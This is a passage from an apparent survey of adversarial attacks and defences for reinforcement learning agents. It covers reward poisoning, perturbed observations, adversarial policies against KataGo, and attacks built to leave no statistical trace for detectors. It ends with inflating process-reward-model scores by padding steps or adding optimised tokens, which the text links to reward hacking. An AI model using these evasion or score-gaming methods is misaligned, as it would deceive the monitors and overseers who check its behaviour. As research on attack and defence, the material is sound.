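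In simulations of the sign-reversing attack, the filter kept the data rate higher and more stable. A stricter limit of one standard deviation did even better. But sign reversal is easier to filter out than an attack that scales rewards down. Suppose recent rewards have a mean of 1.2 and a standard deviation of 0.3, so a filter with a limit of two standard deviations accepts anything from 0.6 to 1.8. The filter would discard a reversed reward of −1.2, which clipping would leave unchanged. If the attacker instead multiplied the reward by 0.6, the agent would receive 0.72, which passes. Accepting such rewards also pulls the mean down, which lets the attacker reduce later rewards further.

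Tashman and Cherkaoui do not show how the filter performs against scaling, even though scaling was the more harmful attack at the high threshold. They expect the filter to work against many kinds of manipulation because it detects unusual rewards rather than a particular attack. An attacker can get around it by keeping each change small, or by tampering with the first ten rewards to influence what the filter classifies as normal.

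## Attackers that learn to defeat a finished agent

An attacker who cannot interfere with training must attack the finished policy as it is. Huang and colleagues perturbed every image a game-playing agent saw, without considering what would happen later in the game. Other attackers plan ahead, which is easier against a finished policy because it stays the same, so they can play against it repeatedly and learn how it responds.

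### Choosing when to attack and where to lead the agent

In Pong, a wrong move is costly when the ball is about to reach the paddle but hardly matters when the ball is on the other side of the screen. Lin, Hong and colleagues (2017), in *Tactics of Adversarial Attack on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, used this to save effort. Their strategically timed attack measures how strongly the agent prefers one action to another:

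c(s) = probability of the most likely action − probability of the least likely action

The attacker perturbs the image only when c(s) reaches a chosen threshold, and then tries to make the agent take the action it ranks lowest. A DQN outputs Q-values instead of action probabilities, so the attacker first converts them to probabilities with a softmax function. On average over five Atari games, perturbing 25% of the images lowered the score as much as perturbing all of them.

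In the same team's "enchanting" attack, the attacker tries to lead the agent to a particular state. The attacker first trains a model that predicts future video frames from the current frame and a sequence of actions. During the game, the attacker samples 2,000 action sequences, keeps the 400 whose predicted outcomes are closest to the target state, and samples new sequences similar to those. After several rounds, the attacker picks the best sequence and perturbs the image so that the agent takes the first action in that sequence. The attacker then plans again from the new state, in case the agent did something else.

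In three of the five games, this worked more than 70% of the time for targets up to 40 steps away. It worked less often in Seaquest and Chopper Command, where enemies appear at random and the model's predictions were less accurate. Lin and colleagues chose the targets by letting the agent take random actions and recording where it ended up. The experiment therefore shows that an attacker can steer an agent, but not that the attacker can cause a particular disaster.

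### Learning the best attack

The timed attack relies on a rule of thumb. Russo and Proutiere (2019), in *Optimal Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Policies*, instead treated the attack as an MDP in which the attacker is the agent. The attacker sees the true state s and chooses a false state s̄ to show the victim, at a distance of at most ε from s. The probability of the next state is

P̄(s′ | s, s̄) = Σ π(a | s̄) · P(s′ | s, a)

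The sum is over all actions a. The victim's policy π chooses an action based on the false state, but the environment's next state depends on the true one. If the attacker's reward is the victim's reward with the sign reversed, the best policy in this MDP is the most damaging attack possible within the limit ε. An attacker who knows neither the task nor the victim's policy can approximate this attack with reinforcement learning, using only the states and rewards. The main drawback is the amount of practice the attacker needs against the victim.

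In Pong, Russo and Proutiere's attacker could shift either the ball or one of the paddles by a single pixel in each frame. After the attacker had practiced for 500 games, a DQN that normally achieved the maximum score got about −20 against it.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary*, a different team from the Zhang and colleagues who attacked Q-learning, tried the approach on simulated robots trained with PPO. They compared it with an attack that changes the robot's action as much as possible at every step, and with Robust Sarsa, the strongest earlier attack, which uses estimates of each action's long-run value. The average scores were:

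| Robot | No attack | Largest change at each step | Robust Sarsa | Learned attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,167 | 1,410 | 794 | 636 |
| Walker2d | 4,472 | 2,869 | 1,336 | 1,086 |
| Ant | 5,687 | 1,759 | 268 | −872 |
| HalfCheetah | 7,117 | 1,836 | 489 | −660 |

The earlier attacks stopped Ant and HalfCheetah from making much progress. The learned attack made them run the wrong way.

### Why the worst change at each step is not the worst attack

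Suppose room D in the four-room example has a second door, and going through it gives the agent a reward of −5. A trained agent never uses this door. An attacker who always pushes the agent towards the action it rates lowest makes it leave from room A, where it still earns 0.5. An attacker who plans ahead lets the agent walk forward and collect the coin, then makes it take the second door in D. The agent's discounted return from A is then 0.81 − 0.9³ × 5 = −2.84.

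The attacker that considers each step separately makes a mistake by relying on the agent's own Q-values. Walking forward is worth 0.81 only if the agent acts well afterwards, and the attacker can prevent that.

*Understanding Adversarial Attacks on Observations in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Qiaoben, Ying and colleagues, 2021) gives similar examples on grids. In one, the route to the worst outcome includes a square where the victim must take its usual action, so an attacker who disturbs it at every step keeps it from getting there. A timed attack can leave the victim alone at such a square. In the four rooms, it could wait until the agent reaches D, where the agent's preference is strongest. But if leaving from A gave a reward of −2 instead of 0.5, the agent would have a strong preference there too, and a timed attacker might attack in A and inflict only −2.

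Planning does not always give the attacker a large advantage. Russo and Proutiere compared attacks on a grid of 36 squares with exits in two corners, where the attacker could make the agent believe it was on a neighbouring square. Under the optimal attack, the agent never got out from 27 of the 34 possible starting squares. A step-by-step attack that aimed for the action with the lowest Q-value trapped it from 26, while a version of Huang and colleagues' attack, also step-by-step, did so from only 10.

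Learning a perturbation for every pixel is also slow, since an Atari agent's input has more than 6,000 dimensions. Qiaoben and colleagues therefore first train a separate policy to earn as little reward as possible, and then compute perturbations that make the victim imitate it.

An attacker may want a particular behaviour rather than the lowest reward. If a robot earns rewards by collecting coins, an attack that minimises its reward may just keep it away from the coins, while a saboteur might want it to run into a bomb. *RAT* (Bai, Liu and colleagues, 2024) has people compare pairs of short clips of behaviour and trains a policy to behave the way they prefer. The attacker then perturbs the victim's observations so that the victim behaves like this policy. The attacker does not need to know the victim's rewards.

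### Memory and smoothness as defences

Zhang and colleagues also tested an agent that used a table instead of a neural network. It had learned the best route across a small grid with traps, but an attacker who shifted the agent's apparent position by one square could make it walk into a trap repeatedly. Some of the weakness therefore lies in the policy itself, and making a neural network less sensitive to small changes in its input cannot remove all of it.

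Under attack, the agent can no longer work out where it is from a single observation, but it may be able to from a series of them. On the grid, a policy that kept track of its history with just eight internal states earned almost the full reward despite the attack. For the robots, Zhang and colleagues used networks with memory and alternated between training each agent and training an attacker to perturb its observations. They also penalised the agent if small changes in its observations led to large changes in its actions.

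With all three measures, the agent scored 5,359 on Ant without an attack and 3,765 under the most damaging of hundreds of attacks. The ordinary agent scored −872 under attack, and memory alone raised that only to −513. The attacks included the kind the agent had trained against, so the result is weaker evidence of how it would cope with a new kind.

Russo and Proutiere proved a bound that explains why smoothness helps. If the perturbation can shift the action probabilities by at most q in any state, the value the victim loses is at most

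2q/(1 − γ) · (R + γ · V)

where R is the largest reward and V the largest value of the policy without an attack, both in absolute terms. A smoother policy has a smaller q. The guarantee is weak for long tasks, however. With γ = 0.99 and values as large as the rewards allow, it rules out the worst conceivable loss only if q is below 0.01.

### Attacking through ordinary moves

All of these attackers need some control over the victim's sensor readings. A pedestrian cannot edit the pixels in a car's camera image, but can step into the road. In *Adversarial Policies*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) asked whether an attacker could defeat an agent just by acting in the same environment. As in the observation attacks, they kept the victim fixed and trained the attacker against it, rewarding the attacker only for winning.

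In one of their games, a simulated humanoid tries to run past another to a finish line. The adversarial blocker fell to the ground and stayed there in a contorted position, and the runner then fell over without being touched. This blocker won 86% of the time, compared with 47% for a normal one. Training it took about eight hours on four processor cores and used less than 3% as many steps as training the runner.

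To find out why, Gleave and colleagues hid the blocker's position from the runner. The runner then beat the adversarial blocker 99% of the time, although it did worse against normal ones. The adversarial blocker had therefore won by influencing what the runner saw, not by physically blocking it.

Training the runner further against this adversary reduced the adversary's win rate to about 10%. Gleave and colleagues then trained a new adversary against the improved runner, and it won at least as often as the first. It used a different method, lying on the ground and tripping the runner.

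### How an amateur-level program beat KataGo

The humanoid robots were not especially good at their games, which might explain their weakness. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) attacked a much stronger victim, KataGo. KataGo is a freely available program that plays Go, a board game in which players surround territory and capture groups of stones by enclosing them. It learned by playing against itself, and it chooses moves by combining a neural network's evaluations with a search through possible continuations. Search is measured in visits, and with 4,096 visits per move KataGo is much stronger than the best human players.

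The attacker could run KataGo's network on any position but did not use its internal weights. Wang and colleagues trained the adversary in games against a frozen copy of KataGo, using only the adversary's own moves. When searching ahead, the adversary used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's moves, whereas a Go program normally assumes that its opponent will play as it would itself. Because an untrained adversary would lose every game against the full program, it started against early versions of KataGo and moved on to stronger ones as it improved.

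Wang and colleagues' first adversary won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search. It got KataGo to pass while KataGo was behind on points under the computer rules in use, then passed too, which ended the game. Training the adversary took 0.13% as much computing as training KataGo. The researchers then prevented KataGo from passing until passing could no longer affect the result, and the adversary lost all 1,000 games against this version.

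They repeated the attack on the modified program and got an adversary with a different strategy. This adversary leads KataGo to build a large ring of stones around a smaller group, then encloses the ring and captures it. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at over 99% for most of the game, and often detects the danger only one move before the capture.

This adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games against the original KataGo playing with 4,096 visits per move. More search helped KataGo, but even with ten million visits per move, which takes over an hour on good consumer hardware, it lost 72% of 50 games. Human amateurs can beat the adversary, so it did not win by being the better Go player.

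Training the adversary took the equivalent of 2,223 days on one V100 graphics processor, about 14% of the computing used to train KataGo. An attacker who already knows the strategy can use it without this training. One member of the team, a Go expert, studied the adversary's games and then, without a computer's help, won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. The expert even won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start, an advantage that would make a professional almost certain to beat anyone.

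The adversary transferred poorly to other programs. It won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, partly because its search still modeled them as KataGo. But human players using the ring strategy beat both programs, as well as FineArt and Sai, so an attacker may be able to find a weakness in an open program and exploit it in a closed one.

### Attempts to repair KataGo

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of its training games from positions with a ring attack under way. By May 2023, the original adversary lost all 50 test games against a version that used just 32 visits. But after about 1,155 more processor days of training, the adversary won 47% of games against the same version when it used 4,096 visits.

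In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested this defence on later versions of KataGo and tried two others. First, over nine rounds, they trained KataGo against the latest adversary and then trained the adversary against the improved KataGo. Second, they replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which builds up its evaluation from small neighbourhoods of the board, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly. KataGo's developer had suggested that the convolutional network might be learning a local rule that fails for large groups.

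| Victim | Attack | Victim's visits per move | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Gift | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds | Ring, from the last round | 65,536 | 42% |
| After nine rounds | Ring, newly trained | 512 | 81% |
| After nine rounds | Ring, newly trained | 4,096 | 4% |
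| Vision transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

In the new "gift" attack, the adversary gets KataGo to give away two stones needlessly, in a position where KataGo then needs to take one back. The rules forbid any move that repeats an earlier position, so KataGo cannot recapture, and a group of the adversary's stones that had seemed lost survives. KataGo makes this mistake even though its input marks the moves this rule forbids.

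The vision transformer's losses show that the convolutional network did not cause the weakness. Tseng and colleagues think the most likely remaining explanation is self-play, since a program that plays only against copies of itself may never need to learn to judge a ring. Versions of KataGo that had learned to handle one kind of ring through adversarial training still failed on another, even though all the rings pose much the same problem to a person.

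The defences did make attacks harder. Training the new adversary in the table took less than 5% of the computing used to train its victim, but the adversary was almost useless once the victim searched more deeply. Defending against a known adversary also took much less computing than finding a new one. In the nine-round contest, training the adversaries took 18 times as much computing as training the defences. But each defence worked only until someone trained another adversary. Training the last round's adversary took 26% of the computing used to train the version it attacked.

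The most recent network tested, from May 2024, was harder to exploit than the KataGo of 2022, but it lost more than half its games to the larger ring even with 65,536 visits. A human expert could also carry out the attack. Later versions may be more resistant. Tseng and colleagues suggest training against a much wider variety of attacks, or against a population of different opponents instead of copies of the same program. They also suggest updating the victim while attackers are still practising against it, so that they would have no fixed target.

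### Attackers who take no part in the victim's task

Attacking KataGo requires playing against it. In *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Peng, Zheng and colleagues (2025) removed this requirement by having the attacker control bystanders, which share the environment with the victims but neither fight them nor join in their task. These bystanders include a neutral unit in the strategy game StarCraft II and another car on the same road.

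A bystander has no score of its own, and the attacker cannot see the victims' rewards. Peng and colleagues therefore reward the bystanders for signs that the victims are failing, such as damage or delay. Since a bystander sees only its surroundings, a neural network with memory estimates this reward at each step. It learns from the final outcomes by adjusting its estimates until they add up to the right total for each episode.

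On four StarCraft maps, the victims' success rate fell from at least 95% to 10% or less. On a simulated highway it fell from 100% to 12%, and at an intersection from 72% to 28%. These two driving results contradict the paper's summary that the attack reduces success to at most 10% in every scenario.

The bystanders also had some advantages. The neutral StarCraft units had moved at random during the victims' training, so the victims had never met any that behaved with a purpose. At the intersection, three hostile cars faced a single victim and may have just blocked its way. Peng and colleagues report no test like the one in which Gleave and colleagues hid the adversary from the runner, so it is unclear how much of the damage came from misleading the victims and how much from obstructing them. On one map, two bystanders also needed about two million episodes of practice with the victims, which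 an attacker could hardly get outside a simulator.

Retraining the victims against the bystanders raised their success rate under attack from 0% to 80%, but lowered it from 95% to 35% without an attack. PATROL, a defence designed for two-player contests, did better on a map with one victim and one bystander, where the victim succeeded 82% of the time under attack and 98% without an attack. When Peng and colleagues changed the number of bystanders and retrained them, the success rate under attack dropped to 38%.

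## Whether an attack can be detected

A defender whose agent cannot resist an attack may still be able to notice it and shut the agent down. Training KataGo against known attacks left it open to new ones, and hardening an agent also works poorly when the attacker can make large changes to its observations. *Illusory Attacks* (Franzmeyer, McAleer and colleagues, 2022) tested two common defences on simulated control tasks: adding random noise to the observations and training against an attacker. Against small changes, noise improved performance under attack by 61% on average and training improved it by 10%. Against changes four times as large, the improvements were only 15% and 8%.

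### False alarms and missed attacks

A detector uses data to decide between two hypotheses, that the system is running normally or that it is under attack. Let α be the probability of a false alarm, where the detector reports an attack during normal operation, and β the probability of a missed attack, where it fails to report a real one. A detector that always raises the alarm never misses an attack, so a low β means little unless α is also known.

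If the defender knows how probable the data are under each hypothesis, the best test compares the two probabilities and raises the alarm when their ratio passes a threshold. The Neyman–Pearson theorem states that no other test with the same α has a lower β. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL, measures how much evidence the data provide on average:

KL = average over normal data of log [ P(data if normal) / P(data if attacked) ]

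It limits the error rates of every possible test:

α · log[ α/(1 − β) ] + (1 − α) · log[ (1 − α)/β ] ≤ KL

When the divergence is zero, every set of data is equally probable with and without the attack, so any test raises the alarm equally often in both cases. A detector with a false alarm rate of 3% then catches 3% of attacks, which is no better than ignoring the data and raising the alarm at random 3% of the time. No algorithm can improve on this with the same data, so the defender needs different data.

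### An attack that leaves no evidence

Franzmeyer and colleagues illustrate this with a one-step task. It starts in state 1 with probability 1/3 and in state 2 with probability 2/3. The agent observes the state and chooses between two actions, one right for each state. The returns in the paper are consistent with a reward of 2 for the right action in state 1, 1/2 for the right action in state 2, and 0 for a wrong action. Without an attack, the agent earns 1/3 × 2 + 2/3 × 1/2 = 1 on average.

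An attacker who always reports the wrong state reduces this to 0. But the agent now observes state 1 in two-thirds of episodes instead of one-third. A defender who raises the alarm if state 1 appears in most of 31 episodes will have a false alarm rate of 2.7% and miss 2.7% of attacks. The divergence is ⅓ · log 2, or about 0.23 per episode with natural logarithms, and it adds up over independent episodes. (The simulation by Franzmeyer and colleagues puts it at about 0.11.)

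A more careful attacker lies every time the episode starts in state 1, but only half the time when it starts in state 2:

| True state | Reported state | Probability | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1/3 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 1/3 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

The agent observes state 1 in one-third of episodes, just as it would without an attack. The divergence is zero, so even a million episodes of observations would not reveal the attack. The agent's average return is 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/6, so the attacker gives up a sixth of the possible damage. The attacker cannot do more damage without being detected, because each false report of state 1 has to replace a true one, and it has already replaced them all.

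The attack can stay undetected only if the agent does not see its true reward. Franzmeyer and colleagues assume that a deployed agent infers its reward from its observations, which the attacker controls. With the rewards above, an agent that received its true reward would get no reward in two episodes out of three, which never happens in normal operation.

### Results with automated detectors and people

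Franzmeyer and colleagues also tested attacks on four control tasks. They trained an existing anomaly detector on normal runs and set it to raise a false alarm in about 3% of episodes. One of the attacks was the learned attack of Zhang, Chen and colleagues, which simply minimises the agent's reward. Another kept the divergence small. A third, with a divergence of zero, showed the agent a simulated run that responded normally to its actions while the real system failed. The table gives the agent's average score, with the share of episodes that set off the alarm in brackets:

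| Task | No attack | Learned attack | Small divergence | Zero divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 500 (3%) | 9 (100%) | 11 (4%) | 30 (3%) |
| Pendulum | −189 (3%) | −1,387 (100%) | −980 (4%) | −1,205 (3%) |
| Hopper | 958 (3%) | −762 (96%) | −261 (2%) | 679 (3%) |
| HalfCheetah | 2,595 (3%) | −1,644 (100%) | −241 (0%) | 6 (3%) |

The learned attack was easy to detect because the observations it produced broke the laws of motion. In CartPole, for example, the cart seemed to jump sideways. Avoiding detection weakened the attack only a little in CartPole but a great deal in Hopper, where the zero-divergence attack left the agent with most of its score. In an earlier version of the paper, Franzmeyer and colleagues suggest that the Hopper agent moves its foot in much the same way whatever it observes. They also prove that some tasks allow no undetectable attack, such as those where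 the agent can ignore its observations and succeed with a fixed sequence of actions.

Attacked HalfCheetah runs set off the alarm 0% of the time, compared with 3% for normal runs. This difference suggests that the attacked runs could be distinguished from normal ones. The false observations were probably more regular than real ones, and a test for suspiciously regular data might have caught them.

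The size of an attack's changes predicted poorly whether it was detected, although many papers limit size to keep attacks stealthy. One attack on CartPole made changes so small that the agent still scored 485 out of 500, yet the detector caught it 87% of the time. The zero-divergence attack had no limit on the size of its changes.

When Franzmeyer and colleagues counted every detected attack as a complete failure, the small-divergence attack did the most damage on average and the conventional attacks did almost none. This scoring favors the defender, because detecting an attack helps only if it happens in time, and under the learned attack the pole in CartPole fell after about nine steps.

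Ten graduate-level students also watched short clips of CartPole and Pendulum and marked the ones that looked different from a normal run. They marked more than 80% of the clips with conventional attacks, but only 32% of those with the small-divergence attack and 34% of the normal clips. The study was too small to show that the last two rates are equal, and the students were unreliable judges, since they marked a third of the normal clips. The CartPole clips were also only ten frames long.

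### Testing a single observation

Detectors differ in which data they use, and this determines which attacks they can miss. Korkmaz and Brown-Cohen (2023), in *Detecting Adversarial Directions in Deep Reinforcement Learning to Make Robust Decisions*, examine one image at a time and look for signs that an attacker has optimised it. Their detector first finds the action the policy prefers for the image s. The cost J is minus the logarithm of the probability of this action. The detector then changes the image by a small amount η, chosen from the slope of J, and measures how far the new cost departs from a straight-line prediction:

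L = J(s + η) − [ J(s) + slope · η ]

L measures the curvature of J. On ordinary images, L is usually well below zero, which means that J curves downwards. An attacker searches the images near the original for one where J is low for a different action. The search would not stop at an image where J still curved steeply downwards, because a small further step would lower J more. Perturbed images therefore tend to have less downward curvature and a higher L. The detector flags an image when its L is too far from the average in clean games. It needs access to the policy network but no examples of attacks.

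Korkmaz and Brown-Cohen tested the detector on seven Atari games, with its false alarm rate set at 1%. It caught at least 99% of images perturbed with the fast gradient sign method, which Huang and colleagues had used. Against the Carlini–Wagner method, which searches for the smallest change that works, it caught between 71% and 99%, depending on the game.

Korkmaz and Brown-Cohen then gave the attacker full knowledge of the detector and had it search for images that also kept L low. The detection rate fell to between 38% and 85%. Evading the detector made the perturbed images less likely to change the agent's action, and they considered only attacks that lost at most 10% of their effect. An attacker who accepted a larger loss might escape detection more often.

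The 1% here is a share of images, whereas the 3% in the tests by Franzmeyer and colleagues is a share of episodes. In a game of 2,000 images, a 1% rate means about 20 false alarms, so an operator could not stop the game at every one. An attacker who perturbs every image would still stand out, because even the lowest detection rate, 38%, is far above 1%. An attacker who needs to perturb only one well-timed image has a better chance of going undetected.

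The curvature test would probably miss the simulated runs of Franzmeyer and colleagues, since those observations don't come from a search around the true image. It also can't detect an attack like the one on KataGo, where every observation is genuine.

### Testing a sequence of states

A defender can also check whether each state follows plausibly from the one before. *Balancing detectability and performance of attacks on the control channel* (Russo and Proutiere, 2021) applies this check to an attacker who secretly replaces the agent's actions. The agent knows which action it chose and which state came next, but not which action the environment received.

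The defender doesn't know when the attack will start. A standard method for this situation, CUSUM, keeps a running score c and updates it after every step:

c ← max( 0, c + log [ P(s′ if attacked) / P(s′ if normal) ] )

Both probabilities depend on the previous state and the chosen action. In normal operation, the score keeps falling back to zero. Under attack it rises by an average of I per step, where I is the KL divergence with the two hypotheses swapped. If the defender tolerates one false alarm every T steps, the best possible detection delay is approximately

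log(T) / I

for large T. With one false alarm per million steps, an attack with I = 0.6 takes about 23 steps to detect, and one with I = 0.2 takes about 69. CUSUM requires the defender to know how the attack changes the probabilities. A defender who does not can use the generalised likelihood ratio, which substitutes whichever attack best explains the recent data.

Russo and Proutiere tested both methods on a simulated warehouse, where the agent orders stock without knowing the coming demand. An unexpected stock level could therefore be due to either an altered order or unusual demand. An attack designed to keep I low took about three times as long to detect as one that only limited the size of the changes, although both did similar damage. The stealthier attack's changes were partly random.

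They also proved that the damage from replacing actions is limited by how much the replacement can change the probabilities of the next state. This test cannot detect an attack that leaves those probabilities unchanged, but such an attack does no harm if the agent's reward depends only on the state and the action the agent chose. The one-step example shows that this link between damage and evidence does not hold for false observations.

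A detector that checks one step at a time can miss an attack. The earlier version of *Illusory Attacks* describes a process that passes through B or C and later through E or F. Under attack, B always leads to E later on, and C to F. Each individual transition is as probable as before, so a detector can find the difference only if it records whether the process passed through B or C.

### What carries over to poisoned rewards

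Reward poisoning leaves the agent's observations and the state transitions unchanged, so a curvature test can't detect it. A detector has to use the rewards, and Russo and Proutiere show in an appendix how to include them. The divergence then has two parts, one for the next state and one for the reward. Their attacker affects both by changing actions, whereas an attacker who changes only rewards affects only the reward part.

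If the true reward for a step is always the same and the defender knows it, one false reward is enough to prove tampering. The attacker can avoid detection only where rewards vary by chance. Suppose the reward for stepping from A to B in the four rooms averages 0, with normally distributed noise that has a standard deviation of 1. Lowering the average by 0.32, enough to make the agent turn round, produces a divergence of 0.32²/2, or about 0.05, per poisoned reward. With one false alarm per million such rewards, the defender needs about 270 poisoned rewards to detect the change. But once the attack has worked, the agent takes the penalised step in only one episode in twenty. The attacker therefore has few rewards to alter, and the defender needs about 5,400 episodes to collect 270 of them.

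This calculation assumes that the defender knows the normal rewards. The defender has no clean record for comparison if the attacker has been present since training began. If the false rewards are a fixed function of the state and action, as in the attacks of Huang and Zhu, the data look exactly like data from an unaltered task with those rewards, so the divergence between the two is zero. The defender can then recognise the attack only by knowing something about what the rewards should be.

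Adaptive attacks are easier to detect in one respect, because the same step can earn different rewards at different times. Under the Fast Adaptive Attack on the five-state chain, the agent at first gets slightly less than 0 for reaching the goal, and later at least 0.9. In a deterministic task, a defender could detect this from a log of past rewards without knowing the true values. The test that Wang, Wang and Wang applied to bandit problems relies on similar inconsistencies. Adapting speeds up an attack but may therefore make it easier to detect, though this matters less where genuine rewards also vary, as people's ratings do.

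The filter that Tashman and Cherkaoui built for their wireless controller is in effect a detector for poisoned rewards. If genuine rewards follow a normal distribution around the recent mean, its limit of two standard deviations wrongly discards about 5% of them, and the stricter limit of one discards about a third. A false alarm here loses only one training step, but such rates would be intolerable if every alarm shut the system down. In the simulations, the attacker knew the environment and the learning algorithm but did not adjust the false rewards to get past the filter.

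A real attacker might plan to evade a detector. *Optimal Attack and Defense for Reinforcement Learning* covers attacks on rewards as well as on states, observations and actions. It shows that the problem of finding the best stealthy attack is itself a Markov decision process, which the attacker can solve in polynomial time. A convincing test of a reward detector would therefore need an attacker who plans to evade the detector, like the one Korkmaz and Brown-Cohen used for images.

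Other defences try to limit the damage without identifying the false rewards. In *Multi-Environment Training Against Reward Poisoning Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning*, for example, Bouhaddi and Adi (2023) train agents in several environments to make them more resistant to poisoning.

### Checking rewards against an independent source

A defender who can't distinguish a false task from a real one needs information from outside the attacked channel. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* studies a related problem, in which faulty sensors or software make the rewards wrong. Traditional learning methods do badly there, even under strong simplifying assumptions. One remedy the paper investigates is giving the agent richer data, as in inverse reinforcement learning, where the agent infers the rewards from the behaviour of someone who already does the task well.

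In the earlier version of their paper, Franzmeyer and colleagues tested whether a trustworthy channel helps an agent, though for observations rather than rewards. In CartPole, they prevented the attacker from altering either the pole readings or the cart readings. An ordinary agent did not benefit, scoring about 10 out of 500 in both cases. An agent that had trained against an attacker scored 182 when the pole readings were protected, but only 16 when the cart readings were. The protected channel therefore has to carry information that matters for the task, and the agent has to learn to rely on it.

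For rewards, the simplest trustworthy channel is an audit, in which someone works out the true reward for a sample of steps and compares it with the reward the agent received. If an attacker has altered a fraction f of the rewards, the probability that n random checks find at least one of them is

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

The evasion attack that stopped Hopper from hopping changed 2% of the rewards, so checking 149 randomly chosen rewards would have had a 95% chance of exposing it. Backdoors are much harder to find this way. TrojDRL poisoned as little as 0.025% of the training steps, so the same chance of detection would take about 12,000 checks. SleeperNets needed to poison only 0.001% in Breakout, which would take well over 100,000. Checking that many rewards is feasible if software can recompute them, but not if people have to judge each one.

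The defender needs fewer checks if it chooses steps where the agent takes an action it usually avoids. In the four rooms without noise, a defender who picked episodes at random would need to check 59 to have a 95% chance of finding a poisoned step from A to B, because the agent takes that step in only one episode in twenty. A defender who checked only episodes where the agent took that step would find the false reward at the first check. The defender must keep its choice of steps secret until the rewards have arrived, or the attacker can avoid poisoning those steps.

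## Attacks on step-by-step rewards for language models

Rewards are easy to audit when software can recompute the true reward for each step. Software usually cannot do this for a line of reasoning in a mathematical solution, so developers train a second model to evaluate it. This process reward model, or PRM, takes the question and the solution so far and scores the latest step, usually between 0 and 1. The scores can serve as intermediate rewards for the language model that writes the solutions. A PRM can make mistakes, so the language model can learn the wrong behavior even when no attacker has tampered with the rewards.

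### How step scores become one score

*Stop Summation* (Cheng, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) describes reasoning as a Markov decision process. The state is the question plus the steps written so far, the action is the next step, and the reward is the PRM's score for that step. The main alternative is a single reward at the end, based only on whether the final answer matches the known one. That reward is harder to exploit, but it does not identify which step was wrong.

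Developers also use PRMs to choose the best of several finished solutions, for which they need one score per solution. *VersaPRM* (2025) lists three rules: take the last score, the lowest or the average. Suppose a solution has three steps with scores of 0.9, 0.2 and 0.95, and someone then adds three more steps that score 0.95 each:

| Rule | Original solution | With three added steps |
|---|---|---|
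| Last score | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Lowest score | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Average | 0.68 | 0.82 |

The right rule for scoring a whole solution depends on what the step scores mean, according to *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025). Some PRMs estimate whether each step is correct. In that case the 0.2 indicates a probable error, which later steps do not undo, so the lowest score is a sensible choice. Other PRMs estimate the chance of reaching the right answer from the current point. The solution has then recovered since the 0.2, and the last score already reflects the recovery.

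The average is easy to inflate. As Shihab, Afrin and colleagues (2026), in *EST-PRM*, show, adding m steps with an average score of u to k steps with an average score of r changes the overall average by

m/(k + m) · (u − r)

If a solution's reward is the average of its step scores, padding raises the reward whenever it scores better than the rest of the solution. If only the last step's score counts, one high-scoring closing step is enough to earn a high reward. If the reward is the lowest step score, adding steps at the end can never raise it.

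### Where false scores come from

A false score can arise in three ways. First, an attacker can write text that a trained PRM scores too highly, for example to get a wrong solution chosen over a right one. This is similar to how Huang and colleagues showed perturbed images to game-playing agents. Second, a language model in training can come across such text without any attacker and learn to produce more of it because it earns reward. Researchers call this reward hacking. The bicycle-riding agent likewise learned to go round in circles without an attacker. Third, an attacker can corrupt the data from which the PRM or the language model learns, which is the attack closest to reward poisoning.

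### Text that misleads a finished scorer

*Reward Under Attack* (Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues, 2026) tests PRMs in three tiers: fixed edits to solutions, text optimised against the PRM, and training a language model on the PRM's scores. It covers Skywork-o1-Open-PRM, in sizes of 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, and Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B. A solution's overall score is its last step's score for the Skywork models and its lowest step score for the Qwen model.

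The fixed edits require no access to the PRM. Harmless ones, such as rephrasing a step, nearly always changed the score by less than 0.1. Edits that make the solution wrong, or leave it without a matching question, should lower the score a great deal, but often they did not. The average changes for the two 7-billion-parameter models were:

| Edit | Qwen | Skywork |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers in the question changed | −0.85 | −0.45 |
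| False assumption inserted | −0.78 | −0.15 |
| Question swapped for another | −0.32 | −0.20 |
| Question removed | −0.07 | −0.20 |

Tiwari and colleagues write in the main text that Skywork reliably penalised swapped questions and Qwen largely missed them, but these averages suggest the reverse. They conclude that current PRMs are "fluency detectors rather than reasoning verifiers". Skywork's weak reaction to false assumptions fits this description, but Qwen's large drops in the first two rows do not.

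Adding or reordering whole steps changes PRM scores more than rewording steps does. Shihab and colleagues made such changes to 4,687 solutions without altering the final answers. Adding redundant steps raised the score from one PRM, Qwen, by more than 10% in 48% of the solutions. Reordering steps raised the score from another, Math-Shepherd, by more than 10% in 33% of them.

In their second tier, Tiwari and colleagues simulated an attacker who has the PRM's internal weights. They optimised a sequence of up to 100 tokens (words or pieces of words) to raise the scores of eight flawed solutions to problems from the 2024 AIME, a difficult American school competition. They then added the same sequence to eight flawed solutions from the 2025 competition:

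| PRM | Score without the sequence | Score with 100 added tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork, 1.5 billion parameters | 0.31 | 0.92 |
| Skywork, 7 billion parameters | 0.32 | 0.38 |
| Qwen, 7 billion parameters | 0.29 | 0.25 |

The attack worked strongly on only one of the three models, although the paper's introduction presents scores above 0.9 as a general finding. Tiwari and colleagues suggest that the larger Skywork model resists the attack because of its size, and that the lowest-score rule protects Qwen because raising one step's score lowers others. Both explanations are at most plausible, because the evidence comes from only eight test problems and three models.

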